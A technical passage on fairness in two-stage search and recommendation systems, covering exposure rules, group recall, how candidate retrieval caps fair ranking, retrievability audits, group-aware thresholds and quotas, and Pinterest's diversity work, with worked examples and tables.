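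Saito and Joachims propose two conditions from the theory of fair division. No item should do better with another item's positions than with its own, and no item should do worse than it would under random order. They choose the ranking that maximises the product of the items' impacts, so no item is left with zero impact. In the example, this ranking shows item 1 to user 1 and item 2 to user 2, and it meets both conditions.

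In simulations with the strongest popularity bias, 40% of items had over 10% less impact under proportional exposure than in random order, and 80% did under sorting. The new rule avoided such losses, but users lost more under it as popularity became more uneven. Random order is also a low standard when there are many items. With 500 candidates for ten places, each listing would appear on the page only 2% of the time.

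*Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires each item's total income to be proportional to its relevance. It calculates income as exposure times the income that one unit of exposure brings at that moment. News stories earn more from early exposure, and restaurants earn more when hungry people are nearby. If two equally relevant restaurants each get 100 units of exposure, one at dinner time at 0.50 a unit and the other in mid-afternoon at 0.10 a unit, the first earns 50 and the second earns 10.

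To apply this rule, a platform needs reliable estimates of what exposure is worth in each situation. Li, Yang and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on advertising and shopping logs, not on a live platform. The rule also makes the platform responsible for differences it may not have caused, such as differences in restaurants' prices.

### Sellers with different needs

Equal treatment may not give sellers what they need. In *Equity vs. Equality*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) note that established brands often care most about sales, while new ones also want to become known. The paper gives each seller a value per unit of exposure, a value per sale and a target for total gain. A ranking is fair if every seller's gain is the same fraction of its target. Proportional exposure is the special case in which only exposure has value and the target is the seller's average relevance.

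The choice of targets can determine which seller gets more exposure. Suppose two sellers have listings with relevance 0.5. The newcomer values a unit of exposure at 1 and a sale at 1, so each unit of exposure brings it 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The established brand values only sales, at 2 each, so each unit brings it 0.5 × 2 = 1. If their targets are equal, the rule gives the brand 60% of the exposure and the newcomer 40%, because the newcomer gains more from each unit. The newcomer can get more exposure than the brand only if it has a higher target.

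Tu and colleagues suggest that platforms could get these targets from sellers, for instance from the fee each would pay for exposure. But any seller could then claim a larger share by reporting a higher target. If the targets depended on what sellers would pay, the system would start to resemble an advertising auction, which favours sellers with money.

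## What the candidate cut does to fairness

All the requirements in the last section divide exposure among the items the system can show, and the retrieval stage decides which items those are. The ranking stage can't add candidates, so the final list can be no fairer than the fairest list that can be made from the ones it receives. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang and Joachims warn that if the first stage finds too few relevant items from some group, the set of candidates can be "irrecoverably unfair."

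### Group recall

Overall recall does not show whose items retrieval misses. Group recall does, because it is recall@K calculated separately for the relevant items of each group:

group recall@K = (relevant items from the group among the K retrieved) ÷ (all relevant items from the group)

The request for green linen curtains has 60 relevant listings from large sellers and 40 from small sellers. The table compares two sets of 500 candidates that the shop might retrieve.

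| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant large-seller listings retrieved | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Relevant small-seller listings retrieved | 10 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Group recall, large sellers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Group recall, small sellers | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Overall recall | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Overall recall is an average of the group recalls, weighted by each group's share of the relevant items. In case A that is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64. A retrieval stage that found 64% of each group's relevant listings would have the same overall recall. The smaller a group's share, the less its losses affect overall recall. If small sellers had two of the 100 relevant listings, missing both would lower overall recall by 0.02.

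Group recall is even harder to measure than overall recall, because it also requires knowing which group each item belongs to. A shop knows how large its sellers are, but a search engine may have no record of an author's gender or home country. Jänich (2025) writes in *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results* that such labels are often incomplete or missing.

### The exposure ceiling

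The ten places on the shop's page have a total exposure of 4.54. In case A, the shop could put small sellers' relevant listings in first, fourth and fifth place, giving them an exposure of 1 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.82, or 40% of the total. The other seven places can go to relevant listings from large sellers, so all ten results are still relevant. Small sellers can therefore get exposure in line with their 40% share of the relevant listings, even though retrieval missed three quarters of them.

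In case B, small sellers have only two relevant listings among the candidates. Even in the top two places, those listings get 1.63 of the 4.54 total exposure, or 36%, so no ordering of the candidates can give them 40%.

| Small sellers' relevant listings among the candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of exposure they can get | 22% | 36% | 47% | 56% | 65% | 100% |

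This ceiling rises quickly because the page is short, and three listings are enough to allow a 40% share. So for a group as a whole, the ceiling matters only when retrieval finds very few of its items.

Longer lists behave differently. In *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024) studied lists of 100 documents and concluded that a group gains much more exposure from having extra documents in the list than from having its existing documents moved up. With the usual logarithmic weights, the top ten documents in such a list get 22% of the exposure, while the bottom forty get 30%. This assumes that some users read to the hundredth place. If the page showed only ten documents, the bottom forty would get no exposure.

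The ceiling is much stricter for individual listings. In case A, 30 relevant listings from small sellers get no exposure, whatever the ranking stage does. Suppose the shop gives small sellers 40% of the exposure and large sellers the rest, and rotates the relevant candidates within each group. Each small-seller listing that retrieval found then gets an average exposure of 0.18 per request, and each large-seller listing gets 0.05. The two groups get the same average exposure over all their relevant listings. But the ten small-seller listings that retrieval found get 3.6 times as much exposure as equally relevant listings from large sellers, because they in effect receive the share of the 30 missing listings.

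A similar limit applies to buyers. If retrieval returned only blackout curtains, no ranking could serve the buyers who want sheer ones.

### Merit counted on the candidates alone

The shop may not notice this, because the ranking stage only has data on the candidates. In case A, small sellers have 10 of the 64 relevant candidates, or 16%. If the shop measures merit on the candidate set, a ranking model that gives them 16% of the exposure meets the requirement that exposure be proportional to merit. If the shop measured merit on the whole pool, small sellers would be due 40%.

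| What the shop counts | Small sellers' share |
|---|---|
| All listings in the pool | 20% |
| Relevant listings in the pool | 40% |
| Relevant listings among the candidates, case A | 16% |
| Relevant listings among the candidates, case B | 4% |

Worse retrieval makes the requirement easier to meet. In case B, small sellers have 2 of the 56 relevant candidates, or 3.6%. Tenth place gets 6.4% of the page's exposure, so a page whose only small-seller listing is in tenth place would appear to favour small sellers.

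The mistake is easy to make because much of the research on fair ranking starts from a given set of documents. The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) describes methods that treat relevance as already known, or well estimated by an earlier model, and only address how to divide exposure fairly on that basis. The formulas would work just as well on the whole pool, but the shop would have to know how many relevant listings retrieval missed, and that data is hard to get.

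A random sample would not help much, because if 100 of a million listings are relevant, 10,000 randomly chosen listings would contain about one relevant listing. The shop could instead retrieve many more listings than usual with each of several different methods and have people grade the results. This would give a better count, but it would still leave out any relevant listing that all the methods miss.

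### Ways round the ceiling

A ranking model could raise small sellers' exposure in case B by including irrelevant listings. If their two relevant listings take the top two places and an irrelevant one takes tenth, small sellers get 42% of the exposure. Buyers seem to lose little, since nDCG falls by only 6.4%. But none of the 38 relevant listings that retrieval missed benefits. Tenth place goes to a seller whose curtains this buyer doesn't want, so it is unlikely to lead to a sale. This could even harm small sellers later, since buyers will ignore the irrelevant listing and the ranking model may learn from this that small sellers' listings sell badly.

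Some systems let the ranking stage fetch more items. In *Adaptive Re-Ranking with a Corpus Graph* (MacAvaney, Tonellotto and Macdonald, 2022), the system links each document in advance to the documents most similar to it. The ranking model then scores documents in batches, some from the original candidates and others from the neighbours of documents that have scored well so far. This can bring in documents that retrieval missed without increasing the total number scored.

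The method relies on relevant documents being similar to one another. MacAvaney and colleagues checked this on graded web passages and found that 75% of top-graded passages had a nearest graded neighbour that was also top-graded. With BM25 supplying the first candidates, their method raised nDCG by up to 8% and usually added only 2 to 4 milliseconds per 100 documents.

In the shop, a well-ranked pair of linen curtains could bring in similar ones from small sellers. The method doesn't favour any group by itself, so Jänich adapted it to add more documents from under-represented groups, which made exposure fairer without lowering relevance. The ceiling on fairness remains, but it now depends on a larger set of listings. A listing that is neither a candidate nor a neighbour of a high-scoring candidate still gets no exposure.

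The shop could also balance exposure over many requests, as Biega and colleagues proposed. If half of all requests are like case B and give small sellers 36% of the exposure, the other half can give them 44%. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that balances exposure between groups this way. The algorithm is a controller that adjusts the rankings as it collects more data on fairness and relevance.

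Making up lost exposure on other requests can work well for groups if enough of those requests retrieve plenty of their listings. It can't help a listing that retrieval always misses. If the shop's index and embeddings don't change, retrieval will usually miss the same listings whenever a request is repeated. A missed listing can make up its lost exposure only if a different request retrieves it, and buyers will ignore it unless it suits that request.

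### Retrievability

Whether balancing can help a listing therefore depends on how many requests retrieve it. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, introduced a measure of this. The retrievability of an item d is

r(d) = Σ o(q) × f(place of d for request q, c)

The sum runs over all requests q, and o(q) is the weight of each request, such as how often users make it. In the simplest version, f is 1 if d is among the first c results and 0 otherwise. If c is K, the size of the candidate set, r(d) is the number of times d becomes a candidate.

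Suppose buyers search for "linen curtains" 200 times a day, "green linen curtains" 50 times and "sage drapes" 5 times. A listing titled "Green linen curtains" that becomes a candidate for the first two searches has a retrievability of 250, while one titled "Sage flax drapes" that becomes a candidate only for the third has a retrievability of 5.

The idea comes from transport planning. *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a companion paper by the same two researchers, explains that planners measure accessibility by counting, for example, the places to eat within 400 metres of a point. In other versions, distant places count for less. The search equivalent of these versions sets f to 1 divided by the item's rank, so that the tenth result counts a tenth as much as the first, or to some power of that fraction. The all-or-nothing version fits an ordinary cascade better, because the ranking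 stage ignores the order in which candidates arrive.

Researchers usually summarise the scores of a whole collection with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With the items sorted from the lowest r to the highest, it is

G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(dᵢ) ÷ (N × Σ r(dᵢ))

The Gini coefficient of retrievability is 0 if every item has the same retrievability and close to 1 if a single item in a large collection has all of it. Four listings with retrievabilities of 0, 0, 10 and 90 have a Gini coefficient of 0.70.

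Unequal retrievability isn't necessarily unfair, because the measure ignores relevance. Azzopardi and Vinay point out that a site's entry pages may deserve to be easy to find, while spam pages may be easy to find only because their makers used tricks. Group recall accounts for relevance, but the shop needs relevance grades and has to calculate it for each request. Retrievability covers all requests and requires only a log of searches and results.

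The query log has to be large enough, though. In *Querylog-based Assessment of Retrievability Bias in a Large Newspaper Corpus*, Traub, Samar and colleagues (2016) used about 957,000 different queries from real users to measure retrievability in the digital newspaper archive of the National Library of the Netherlands, which has 102.7 million items. The last column of the table shows the share of items that would have been left out even if no item had appeared twice, since each query has only c places.

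| Results counted per query (c) | Items BM25 never retrieved | Smallest share possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 75% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 0% |

The most striking figure, 95%, is mostly due to the number of queries, which was too small for most items to appear in any top ten. At a depth of 100, the number of queries explains very little, and so many items are missing because BM25 kept returning the same ones. Traub and colleagues warn that a small set of queries can make the Gini coefficient unrealistically high. The shop would need at least 2,000 different requests before every listing could be a candidate once.

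The result of an audit also depends on the queries used. When there is no query log, researchers often make up queries from common words and phrases in the collection. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (Sinha, Mall and Roy, 2024) compared several sets of artificial queries with real ones from an AOL search log. On a collection of news articles, the Gini coefficient was between 0.31 and 0.46 with artificial queries and 0.60 with real ones. The documents that were easy to find also differed, with minimal or negligible correlation between the scores from artificial and real queries. An audit based on artificial queries could therefore make a shop's search look fair when it hides many sellers.

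The choice of retrieval model can widen the inequality while making results more accurate. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (Penha, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 682,000 music tracks and queries from a large audio platform.

| Retrieval method | Recall@100 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.182 | 0.752 |
| Embeddings trained on clicks | 0.366 | 0.856 |
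| Embeddings trained on generated queries | 0.333 | 0.693 |

Training on clicks doubled recall compared with BM25 but concentrated retrieval on fewer tracks, probably because popular tracks get most of the clicks. When Penha and colleagues trained the model on queries that a language model had written for randomly chosen tracks, more than 62,000 tracks (9% of the collection) that the click-trained model never retrieved became retrievable. Recall fell a little, but it counts only tracks that users clicked, so it can't show whether the newly retrievable tracks were any good.

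### The same vectors in different indexes

The choice of index can also change which items users see, even if the embeddings stay the same. To test this in *Fast Retrieval, Unequal Exposure*, Ayiku, Papon and colleagues trained one two-tower model on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by some 6,000 users. They then searched the same vectors in several ways, retrieving ten films per user each time. Catalogue coverage is the share of all films that appear in at least one user's results.

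| Search method | Catalogue coverage | Recall@10 | nDCG@10 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 5.8% | 0.078 | 0.234 | 0.993 |
| Graph index (HNSW) | 4.6% | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.993 |
| Partitioned index (IVFFLAT) | 26.2% | 0.068 | 0.188 | 0.947 |

With exact search, most films never appeared in anyone's results. More than four times as many appeared with the partitioned index, but recall fell by 14% and nDCG by 20%. Coverage probably rose because, when the index skips a list that contains popular films, less popular films from other lists take their places. These films get in by accident, so there is no reason to think they are the ones that deserve more exposure. Exposure also remained very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.947.

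The experiment was a single run on one small dataset. It also had no ranking model, which might have put the popular films back on top.

*Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval* (Jeunen, 2026) compared indexes at greater depths and on a larger dataset, with 84,428 films and about 201,000 users. With ten films per user, a partitioned index that searched a tenth of its lists covered 6.2% of the catalogue, against 5.6% for exact search, a much smaller gap than in Boston. With 1,000 films per user, it covered 23.5% against 16.0%, with almost the same recall (0.914 against 0.925). The Boston index may have searched fewer of its lists, which would explain both its wider coverage and its lower accuracy.

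Neither kind of search retrieved any of the least popular 40% of films, even with 1,000 places for each user, enough in total to show every film in the catalogue about 2,400 times. Group recall for those films was therefore zero, while overall recall was above 0.9. Overall recall stayed high because the test checked whether retrieval could find a film the user had already rated, and few users had rated the least popular ones.

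A live test suggests that the effect of an index can persist through the later stages. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports a seven-day trial of a new, learned index on a video recommender. Views rose by 279% for videos with fewer than 5,000 previous views and by 54% for those with 5,000 to 50,000. Views of the most popular videos fell by 2%. Since this small loss offset much of the gain, the least popular videos must have had only a small share of views to begin with.

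### When some items are candidates for everyone

Candidate sets can also be unfair because some items appear in far too many of them. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) found in *Random Isn't Always Fair* that this overrepresentation can make random ordering less equal than sorting by relevance. Researchers often treat random ordering as the most equal option because it gives every candidate in a single list the same expected exposure.

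Their example has ten users and ten producers, A to J. Each user gets four candidates and looks only at the item in first place. J is a candidate for all ten users but the least relevant of the four for seven of them. The other producers are candidates for three or four users each. If the system sorts by relevance, each producer comes first for exactly one user.

| Producer | Candidate sets it appears in | Expected views, sorted by relevance | Expected views, random order | Expected views, weighted by 1 ÷ number of sets |
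|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |

In random order, J has a one in four chance of being first for each user, so J gets 2.5 views on average, while D to I get fewer views than they would from sorting. This can happen when a system finds too few candidates for some users and fills the gaps with popular items, which may suit nobody particularly well but appear in many candidate sets.

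Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 1,000 items. Each user had 40 candidates and looked at ten of them. Ten items with low relevance were made much more likely than the others to become candidates. When candidates were shown in random order, the most exposed 1% of items got more than 20% of all views. Partly random orders that favoured relevant items could lower this share only to 6%. The researchers designed the simulation to produce this problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real systems.

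Their solution is to count how many candidate sets each item appears in and give less frequent items a better chance of a high place. The last column of the table shows the simplest version for their example, in which an item's chance of coming first is proportional to 1 divided by its number of candidate sets. J's weight is therefore 1/10 and D's is 1/3, and J's expected views fall from 2.5 to about 1. The full method combines this weight with relevance, and in the simulation it reduced the top 1%'s share of views to 2%. A platform could use the same formula for groups by counting how often each group's items become candidates.

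Perfect equality is usually out of reach even with this method. Bower and colleagues note that an item in only one candidate set can get at most one view. If one user's candidate set has eleven items that no other user's set contains, and the page shows ten, at least one of the eleven will get no views. The weights can't help an item that is in no candidate set, and the researchers acknowledge that correcting for very unequal candidate sets may require changing the sets themselves.

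## Fairness constraints at the retrieval stage

To help listings that are in no candidate set, the shop has to change what it retrieves. The simplest way is to reserve places in the candidate set for each group of sellers. If the shop fills 300 of its 500 places with the highest-scoring listings from large sellers and 200 with the highest-scoring from small sellers, the two groups no longer compete for the same places. The hard part is choosing the numbers, because 200 places may be far too few if the retrieval model scores small sellers' listings inaccurately, and more than necessary if it scores them accurately.

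### A threshold for each group

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang and Joachims propose a way to choose these numbers from data. For each group g, the retrieval stage takes the t_g items that its relevance model scores highest. An item that belongs to two groups becomes a candidate if it makes the cut in either. The company sets a target U_g for each group, and the thresholds must satisfy

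average number of relevant items among the group's top t_g ≥ U_g

where the average runs over requests. Wang and Joachims look for the smallest t_g that meets the target, because every extra candidate takes ranking time.

The targets depend on how many relevant items the company thinks the ranking stage needs to build a fair page. Setting them in proportion to each group's number of relevant items requires the same recall for every group. For the green linen curtains, the shop could require 30 relevant listings from large sellers and 20 from small sellers, half of each group's relevant listings.

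This works even if the relevance model is biased. Small sellers' listings compete only with one another for their places, so scoring all of them too low does no harm. If the model also orders them poorly, the shop reaches its target by going further down the list. For example, it might find 30 relevant listings in the large sellers' top 60 but need the small sellers' top 200 to find 20.

### Estimating the number of relevant items from clicks

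The shop doesn't know how many relevant listings are in each group's top t_g, and clicks undercount them because buyers don't see everything. Wang and Joachims assume that a user clicks on an item if the item is relevant and the user sees it. They weight each click by the inverse of the probability that the user saw the item. If 100 buyers want a listing and one in five looks far enough down to see it, the shop records 20 clicks and counts each as five, for the correct total of 100.

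With m logged requests, the estimate for a threshold t is

estimate(t) = (1/m) × Σ min(λ, 1/p) × click

The sum runs over the group's top t items for every request, and p is the chance that the user saw the item. The cap λ stops one click on a rarely seen item from counting as thousands. Capping can only lower the estimate on average, which is safer than raising it when the aim is to avoid promising too much.

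An estimate can still be too high by luck, so Wang and Joachims subtract a safety margin:

lower bound(t) = estimate(t) − √(2V × ln(2/α) ÷ m) − 7tλ × ln(2/α) ÷ (3(m − 1))

V measures how much the weighted clicks vary across requests, and α is the chance that the bound is higher than the true number. The margin shrinks as the log grows.

The shop has to compute this bound for many thresholds and pick one that passes, and the more bounds it checks, the more likely one is to pass by chance. Wang and Joachims offer two rules to address this. Under both, the shop considers thresholds only up to a maximum, such as 50, that is assumed to be large enough to meet the target.

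The union rule splits the allowed chance of error among the thresholds. If the shop accepts a 10% chance of failure and checks 49 thresholds, each bound can be wrong at most 0.2% of the time. All 49 bounds then hold at once at least 90% of the time, so the shop can safely take the smallest threshold whose bound reaches the target. If none does, it takes all 50.

Each bound in the monotone rule can be wrong up to 10% of the time, but the rule accepts a threshold only if the bounds at that threshold and at every larger one reach the target. If t* is the smallest threshold that truly meets the target, every larger threshold meets it too, because taking more items never reduces the number of relevant ones. The rule therefore makes a mistake only if it picks a threshold below t*, which requires the bound at t* − 1 to reach the target. The true number at t* − 1 is below the target, so that bound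 would have to be wrong, which happens at most 10% of the time.

Suppose the estimate for the small sellers' top 10 is 3.60 relevant listings and the target is 3.45, with λ = 100 and V = 25.

| | Monotone rule | Union rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error allowed for each bound | 10% | 0.2% |
| Lower bound with 100,000 logged requests | 3.49 | 3.38 |
| Lower bound with 10,000 logged requests | 2.78 | 1.81 |

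With the larger log, a threshold of 10 passes under the monotone rule if the larger thresholds also pass, but it fails under the union rule. With the smaller log, it fails under both rules, so the shop has to retrieve more small sellers' listings to be sure of having enough.

### A test with simulated clicks

Wang and Joachims tested the rules on a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 search queries with graded results. They treated pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group, which had 14.0 relevant results per query against 6.2 for the advantaged group. They set a target of five relevant items in total, about 1.5 from the advantaged group and 3.5 from the disadvantaged one, which is a quarter of each group's relevant items.

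Each experiment had 50 runs. In each run, 1% of the queries trained the relevance model, 69% supplied simulated clicks and 30% tested the result. The probability that a simulated user saw an item was 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

Both rules found enough relevant items for both groups in every setting. Adding up the relevance model's own scores until they reached the target did not reliably do so. Using the weighted clicks without a safety margin usually worked, with candidate sets no larger than those of the two rules. But it failed more often for the disadvantaged group, especially with little click data. To find 3.5 relevant items for that group, the system had to go further down the list, where users look less often and each click carries a large weight.

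The researchers then replaced a growing share of the model's scores for the disadvantaged group with random noise. Only the union and monotone rules still found enough items every time, by retrieving more candidates. The monotone rule needed fewer candidates than the union rule throughout.

The test conditions were favourable because the simulated users matched the estimate's assumptions exactly and the system had the correct probability of a user seeing each position. Each query also came with its own list of graded pages, so the test did not involve searching millions of pages.

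### What the guarantee leaves open

The target is an average over requests. Three relevant listings from small sellers are enough to give them 40% of the exposure on the shop's page, but an average of three could also mean six on half of the requests and none on the other half, where the ranking stage could do nothing for them. The shop could set separate targets for common types of request, but each type would then have less click data and a larger margin.

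The 10% chance of failure also applies to each group separately, so with ten groups, the theorem still allows at least one to fall short every time. Limiting each group to a 1% chance of failure would give at least a 90% chance that all ten succeed, but would again require larger margins.

The method requires a group label for every item, which some systems don't record. It also assumes that future requests resemble the logged ones, so thresholds set on summer data may be wrong at Christmas.

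A more serious difficulty for a real shop is that every item in a group's top 50 must have had some chance of being seen. If the current retrieval stage never passes on the sage flax drapes, their chance is zero and no weight can make up for it. Wang and Joachims say a company can avoid this by having the system that collects the clicks sometimes show such items. The shop would therefore have to show some of the missing listings before it could work out how many of them to retrieve.

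When the data on a group are poor, the company needs longer candidate lists, which slow down ranking. Wang and Joachims see this as an advantage because it gives the company a reason to collect more data and improve its model for that group. But the shop's candidate list has only 500 places. If the shop can't add more, extra places for small sellers have to come from large sellers, whose own target may then be impossible to meet.

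### Pinterest's changes to both stages

Pinterest, a site where people search for and save images, has tested group-aware retrieval on live traffic. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made fashion and beauty results show a wider range of skin tones. A computer vision model assigns each image to a skin tone range in advance. The company does not try to predict the skin tone or ethnicity of its users.

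Pinterest's diversity metric is the share of requests for which the top results include every skin tone range. It usually covers the top ten results and excludes images that show no skin. The metric does not account for how relevant each group's images are, so it is closer to a minimum share than to exposure in proportion to merit. It also gives no partial credit, so if there are four ranges, a page with three counts the same as a page with one.

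Pinterest changed the ranking stage first. It began with a round robin, which sorts the images in each range by their ranking score and takes the best from each range in turn. This makes the page diverse but ignores how much worse one range's next image may be. Pinterest later replaced it with a determinantal point process, a method that scores a whole set of images by

2θ × (sum of the images' ranking scores) + log det S

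S is a table of how similar the images are to one another, and its determinant, det S, shrinks when the set contains similar images. The setting θ controls how much the ranking scores count.

Suppose the first image has been chosen and there are two candidates for the second. One has a ranking score of 0.8 and a skin tone similar to that in the first image, and the other has a score of 0.5 and a different skin tone. If their similarities to the first image are 0.9 and 0.1, their diversity terms are log(1 − 0.9²) = −1.66 and log(1 − 0.1²) = −0.01. Each candidate's total is 2θ times its ranking score, plus its diversity term. With θ = 1, the totals are −0.06 and 0.99, so the image with the different skin tone is chosen. With θ = 3, they are 3.14 and 2.99, so the image with the similar skin tone is chosen.

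Pinterest also developed three ways to retrieve a more diverse set for the ranking stage to work with.

The system keeps fetching nearest neighbours until it has a minimum number from each range or reaches an upper limit, then cuts the set back to its normal size with a round robin. On the feed for new users, a limit of twice the normal size balanced diversity and speed well. If a group's first relevant image lies beyond the limit, the method misses it.

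**Buckets in the index.** Pinterest splits its vector search across many machines, each of which searches several segments of the data. Every segment returns its K nearest images, and the system merges these lists until K remain. With 100 segments and K = 500, the system discards 49,500 images whose distances it has already calculated. The new version also keeps a bucket of the nearest images from each range while merging. This adds little computation, but it can only save images that some segment returned.

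For text searches, Pinterest uses an operator called Strong-OR, which works like an ordinary "or" but can require a minimum share of the results to meet a condition. As the system scans the index, it accepts any match at first. If the results are on track to fall below the minimum share, it then accepts only images that meet the condition. If too few such images exist, it returns as many as it can find.

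Silva and colleagues tested these changes on live traffic for three to eleven weeks. The table shows the main results for the diversity metric.

| Part of the site | Change | Dates | Diversity metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Round robin at ranking | October 2020 | +250% | No diversification |
| Search | Minimum share at retrieval | August 2022 | +14% | Diversified ranking |
| Related Products | Round robin at ranking | September to November 2020 | +270% | No diversification |
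| Related Products | Buckets at retrieval | December 2022 to March 2023 | About +1% | Diversified ranking |
| New users' feed | Round robin at ranking | September 2021 | +650% | No diversification |
| New users' feed | Fetching more at retrieval | March 2022 | +63% | Apparently diversified ranking |

The 250% gain from the ranking change in Search and the 14% gain from the retrieval change are not directly comparable. Pinterest tested the ranking change on a system with no diversification, and the retrieval change on one that already had it. The percentages are also relative, and Silva and colleagues do not give the starting levels. If 10% of searches showed every skin tone range at first, the ranking change raised that to 35% and the retrieval change then raised it to about 40%, gains of 25 and 5 points. The figures could be quite different if the retrieval change came first, because a ranking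 model that ignores skin tone might leave the newly retrieved images at the bottom of the list. A fair comparison would need four groups of users, with neither change, only the ranking change, only the retrieval change, and both.

In Related Products, the buckets raised the metric by 8% for the whole candidate set but by only about 1% for the results users saw. Silva and colleagues conclude that they need to tune the ranking stage to suit the more diverse candidates. Another likely reason for the small gain is that a page needs only one image from each range, so many requests would already have had enough candidates. Where that is true, it may make sense to change only the ranking stage.

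The result for the new users' feed suggests that retrieval matters more in some places than in others. In the last step, the company added the determinantal point process to the feed's ranking in November 2022. It reports a 462% increase in diversity "due to retrieval diversity alone", but it isn't clear what is being compared.

The gains in diversity did not reduce engagement at Pinterest. In Search, engagement rose with the round robin, again with the method that replaced it, and again with the minimum share at retrieval. In Related Products, the round robin had no clear effect on engagement. Its replacement slightly reduced diversity, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5% and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%. Silva and colleagues think the original system may not have been making the best possible trade-off, so it could become more diverse without becoming less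 useful. A company whose system is already well tuned might not see the same result.

### Caps and quotas inside the vector index

Fetching more candidates and re-selecting gets slow when a few sellers dominate the pool. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Diverse Similarity Search* (Anand, Indyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 20 million products from about 2,500 sellers, seven of which account for more than 90% of the products. The task is to find the 100 products closest to a query, with at most ten from any one seller. If the products near a query had the same mix as the whole collection, the seven big sellers could fill only 70 places. The other 30 would have to come from the remaining 10% of products, so the system would need to fetch about 300 products. With a limit of one product per seller, it would need to fetch more than 900.

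Anand and colleagues instead built the cap on products per seller into a graph index similar to HNSW. To save memory, such indexes drop a link to a point if an existing link leads somewhere close to it. Their index drops the link only if the existing links nearby lead to enough different sellers. The search also never holds more than the permitted number of products from one seller. On the 20 million products, it found 95% of the correct results in about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with more than 8 milliseconds for fetching extra products and then filtering them.

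Both changes were necessary. With the capped search on an ordinary graph, the same query took about 4.5 milliseconds. On a collection of research abstracts with invented seller labels, that combination took 135 milliseconds, compared with 90 for filtering and 25 for the full method. The ordinary graph probably had too few links between different sellers for an efficient search.

A cap per seller prevents one company from filling the list, but it doesn't reserve any places for small sellers. With a cap of ten, the shop needs at least 50 sellers to fill 500 places, and all 50 could be large.

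Group quotas solve that problem. *Multi-Attribute Group Fairness in k-NN Queries on Vector Databases* (On, Schieber and Basu Roy, 2026) studies how to find the closest set of k items with an exact number from each group. With one attribute, such as seller size, this is easy because the system can take the closest items from each group separately, as Wang and Joachims do, except that the company fixes the numbers in advance.

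With two attributes, the choices interact. Suppose the shop wants two listings, one from a small seller and one from a large seller, and also wants one of the two to be from this country and the other from abroad.

| Listing | Distance from the request |
|---|---|
| Small seller, this country | 0.10 |
| Large seller, this country | 0.20 |
| Small seller, abroad | 0.25 |
| Large seller, abroad | 0.90 |

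If the shop starts with the closest listing, it has to add the large seller from abroad, for a total distance of 1.00. The other two listings also meet both quotas, with a total distance of only 0.45. On and colleagues find the best combination by treating the choice as a flow problem, which known algorithms solve quickly. Each candidate is a pipe from a seller size to a country, and each quota fixes how much must flow.

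With three or more attributes, On and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any valid set exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They use a general optimisation solver instead, which gives exact answers but can take much longer. To limit the work, they divide the database by every combination of attributes. Three genders, six ethnicities and three age bands make 54 parts, each with its own index, and the system fetches only a few items from each part that the quotas involve. Their methods ran three to four times as fast as baselines the team designed.

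Exact quotas don't depend on how many relevant items each group has. If only large sellers can satisfy a request, a quota of 200 listings from small sellers still retrieves 200 irrelevant ones. If a group has fewer items than its quota, the search fails.

### Giving every close item the same chance

Retrieval can also be unfair between individual items. An item just inside the cutoff is always a candidate, while one almost as close but just outside it never is. *Near Neighbor* (Har-Peled and Mahabadi, 2019) defines a fair search as one in which every item within a distance r of the request is equally likely to be returned. If 5,000 listings are that close, each should have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being chosen whenever the system returns one.

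Locality-sensitive hashing, a common type of index, uses random functions to sort vectors into buckets, so that close vectors often land in the same bucket. It builds many tables of buckets, each with its own set of functions, and searches the request's bucket in every table. A closer item tends to share more buckets with the request, so the system is more likely to return it. *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri, 2019) gives an example with two items that both count as near, one identical to the request and one at distance r. The first shares the request's bucket in every table and the second in only one on average, so the search will probably return the first.

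Har-Peled and Mahabadi correct this by sampling:

1. The system picks one of the request's buckets at random, with larger buckets more likely.
2. It picks a random item from that bucket.
3. It counts how many of the request's buckets contain the item. Call this number d.
4. It returns the item with probability 1/d, and otherwise starts again.

Suppose one bucket contains A and B, another contains only A, and a third contains A and C. Three of the five entries are A, so the system picks A 3/5 of the time but keeps it only a third of those times. A therefore has a 1/5 chance of being picked and kept in each round. B and C have the same chance because each has one entry and is always kept when picked.

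Counting d exactly is slow when there are many buckets. Har-Peled and Mahabadi estimate it by checking random buckets until one contains the item. They tested this on sets of 10,000 handwritten digits, image descriptors and word vectors. The table shows each method's deviation from equal probabilities as a multiple of the exact method's deviation.

| | Digits | Image descriptors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
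| Sampling with an estimated count | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
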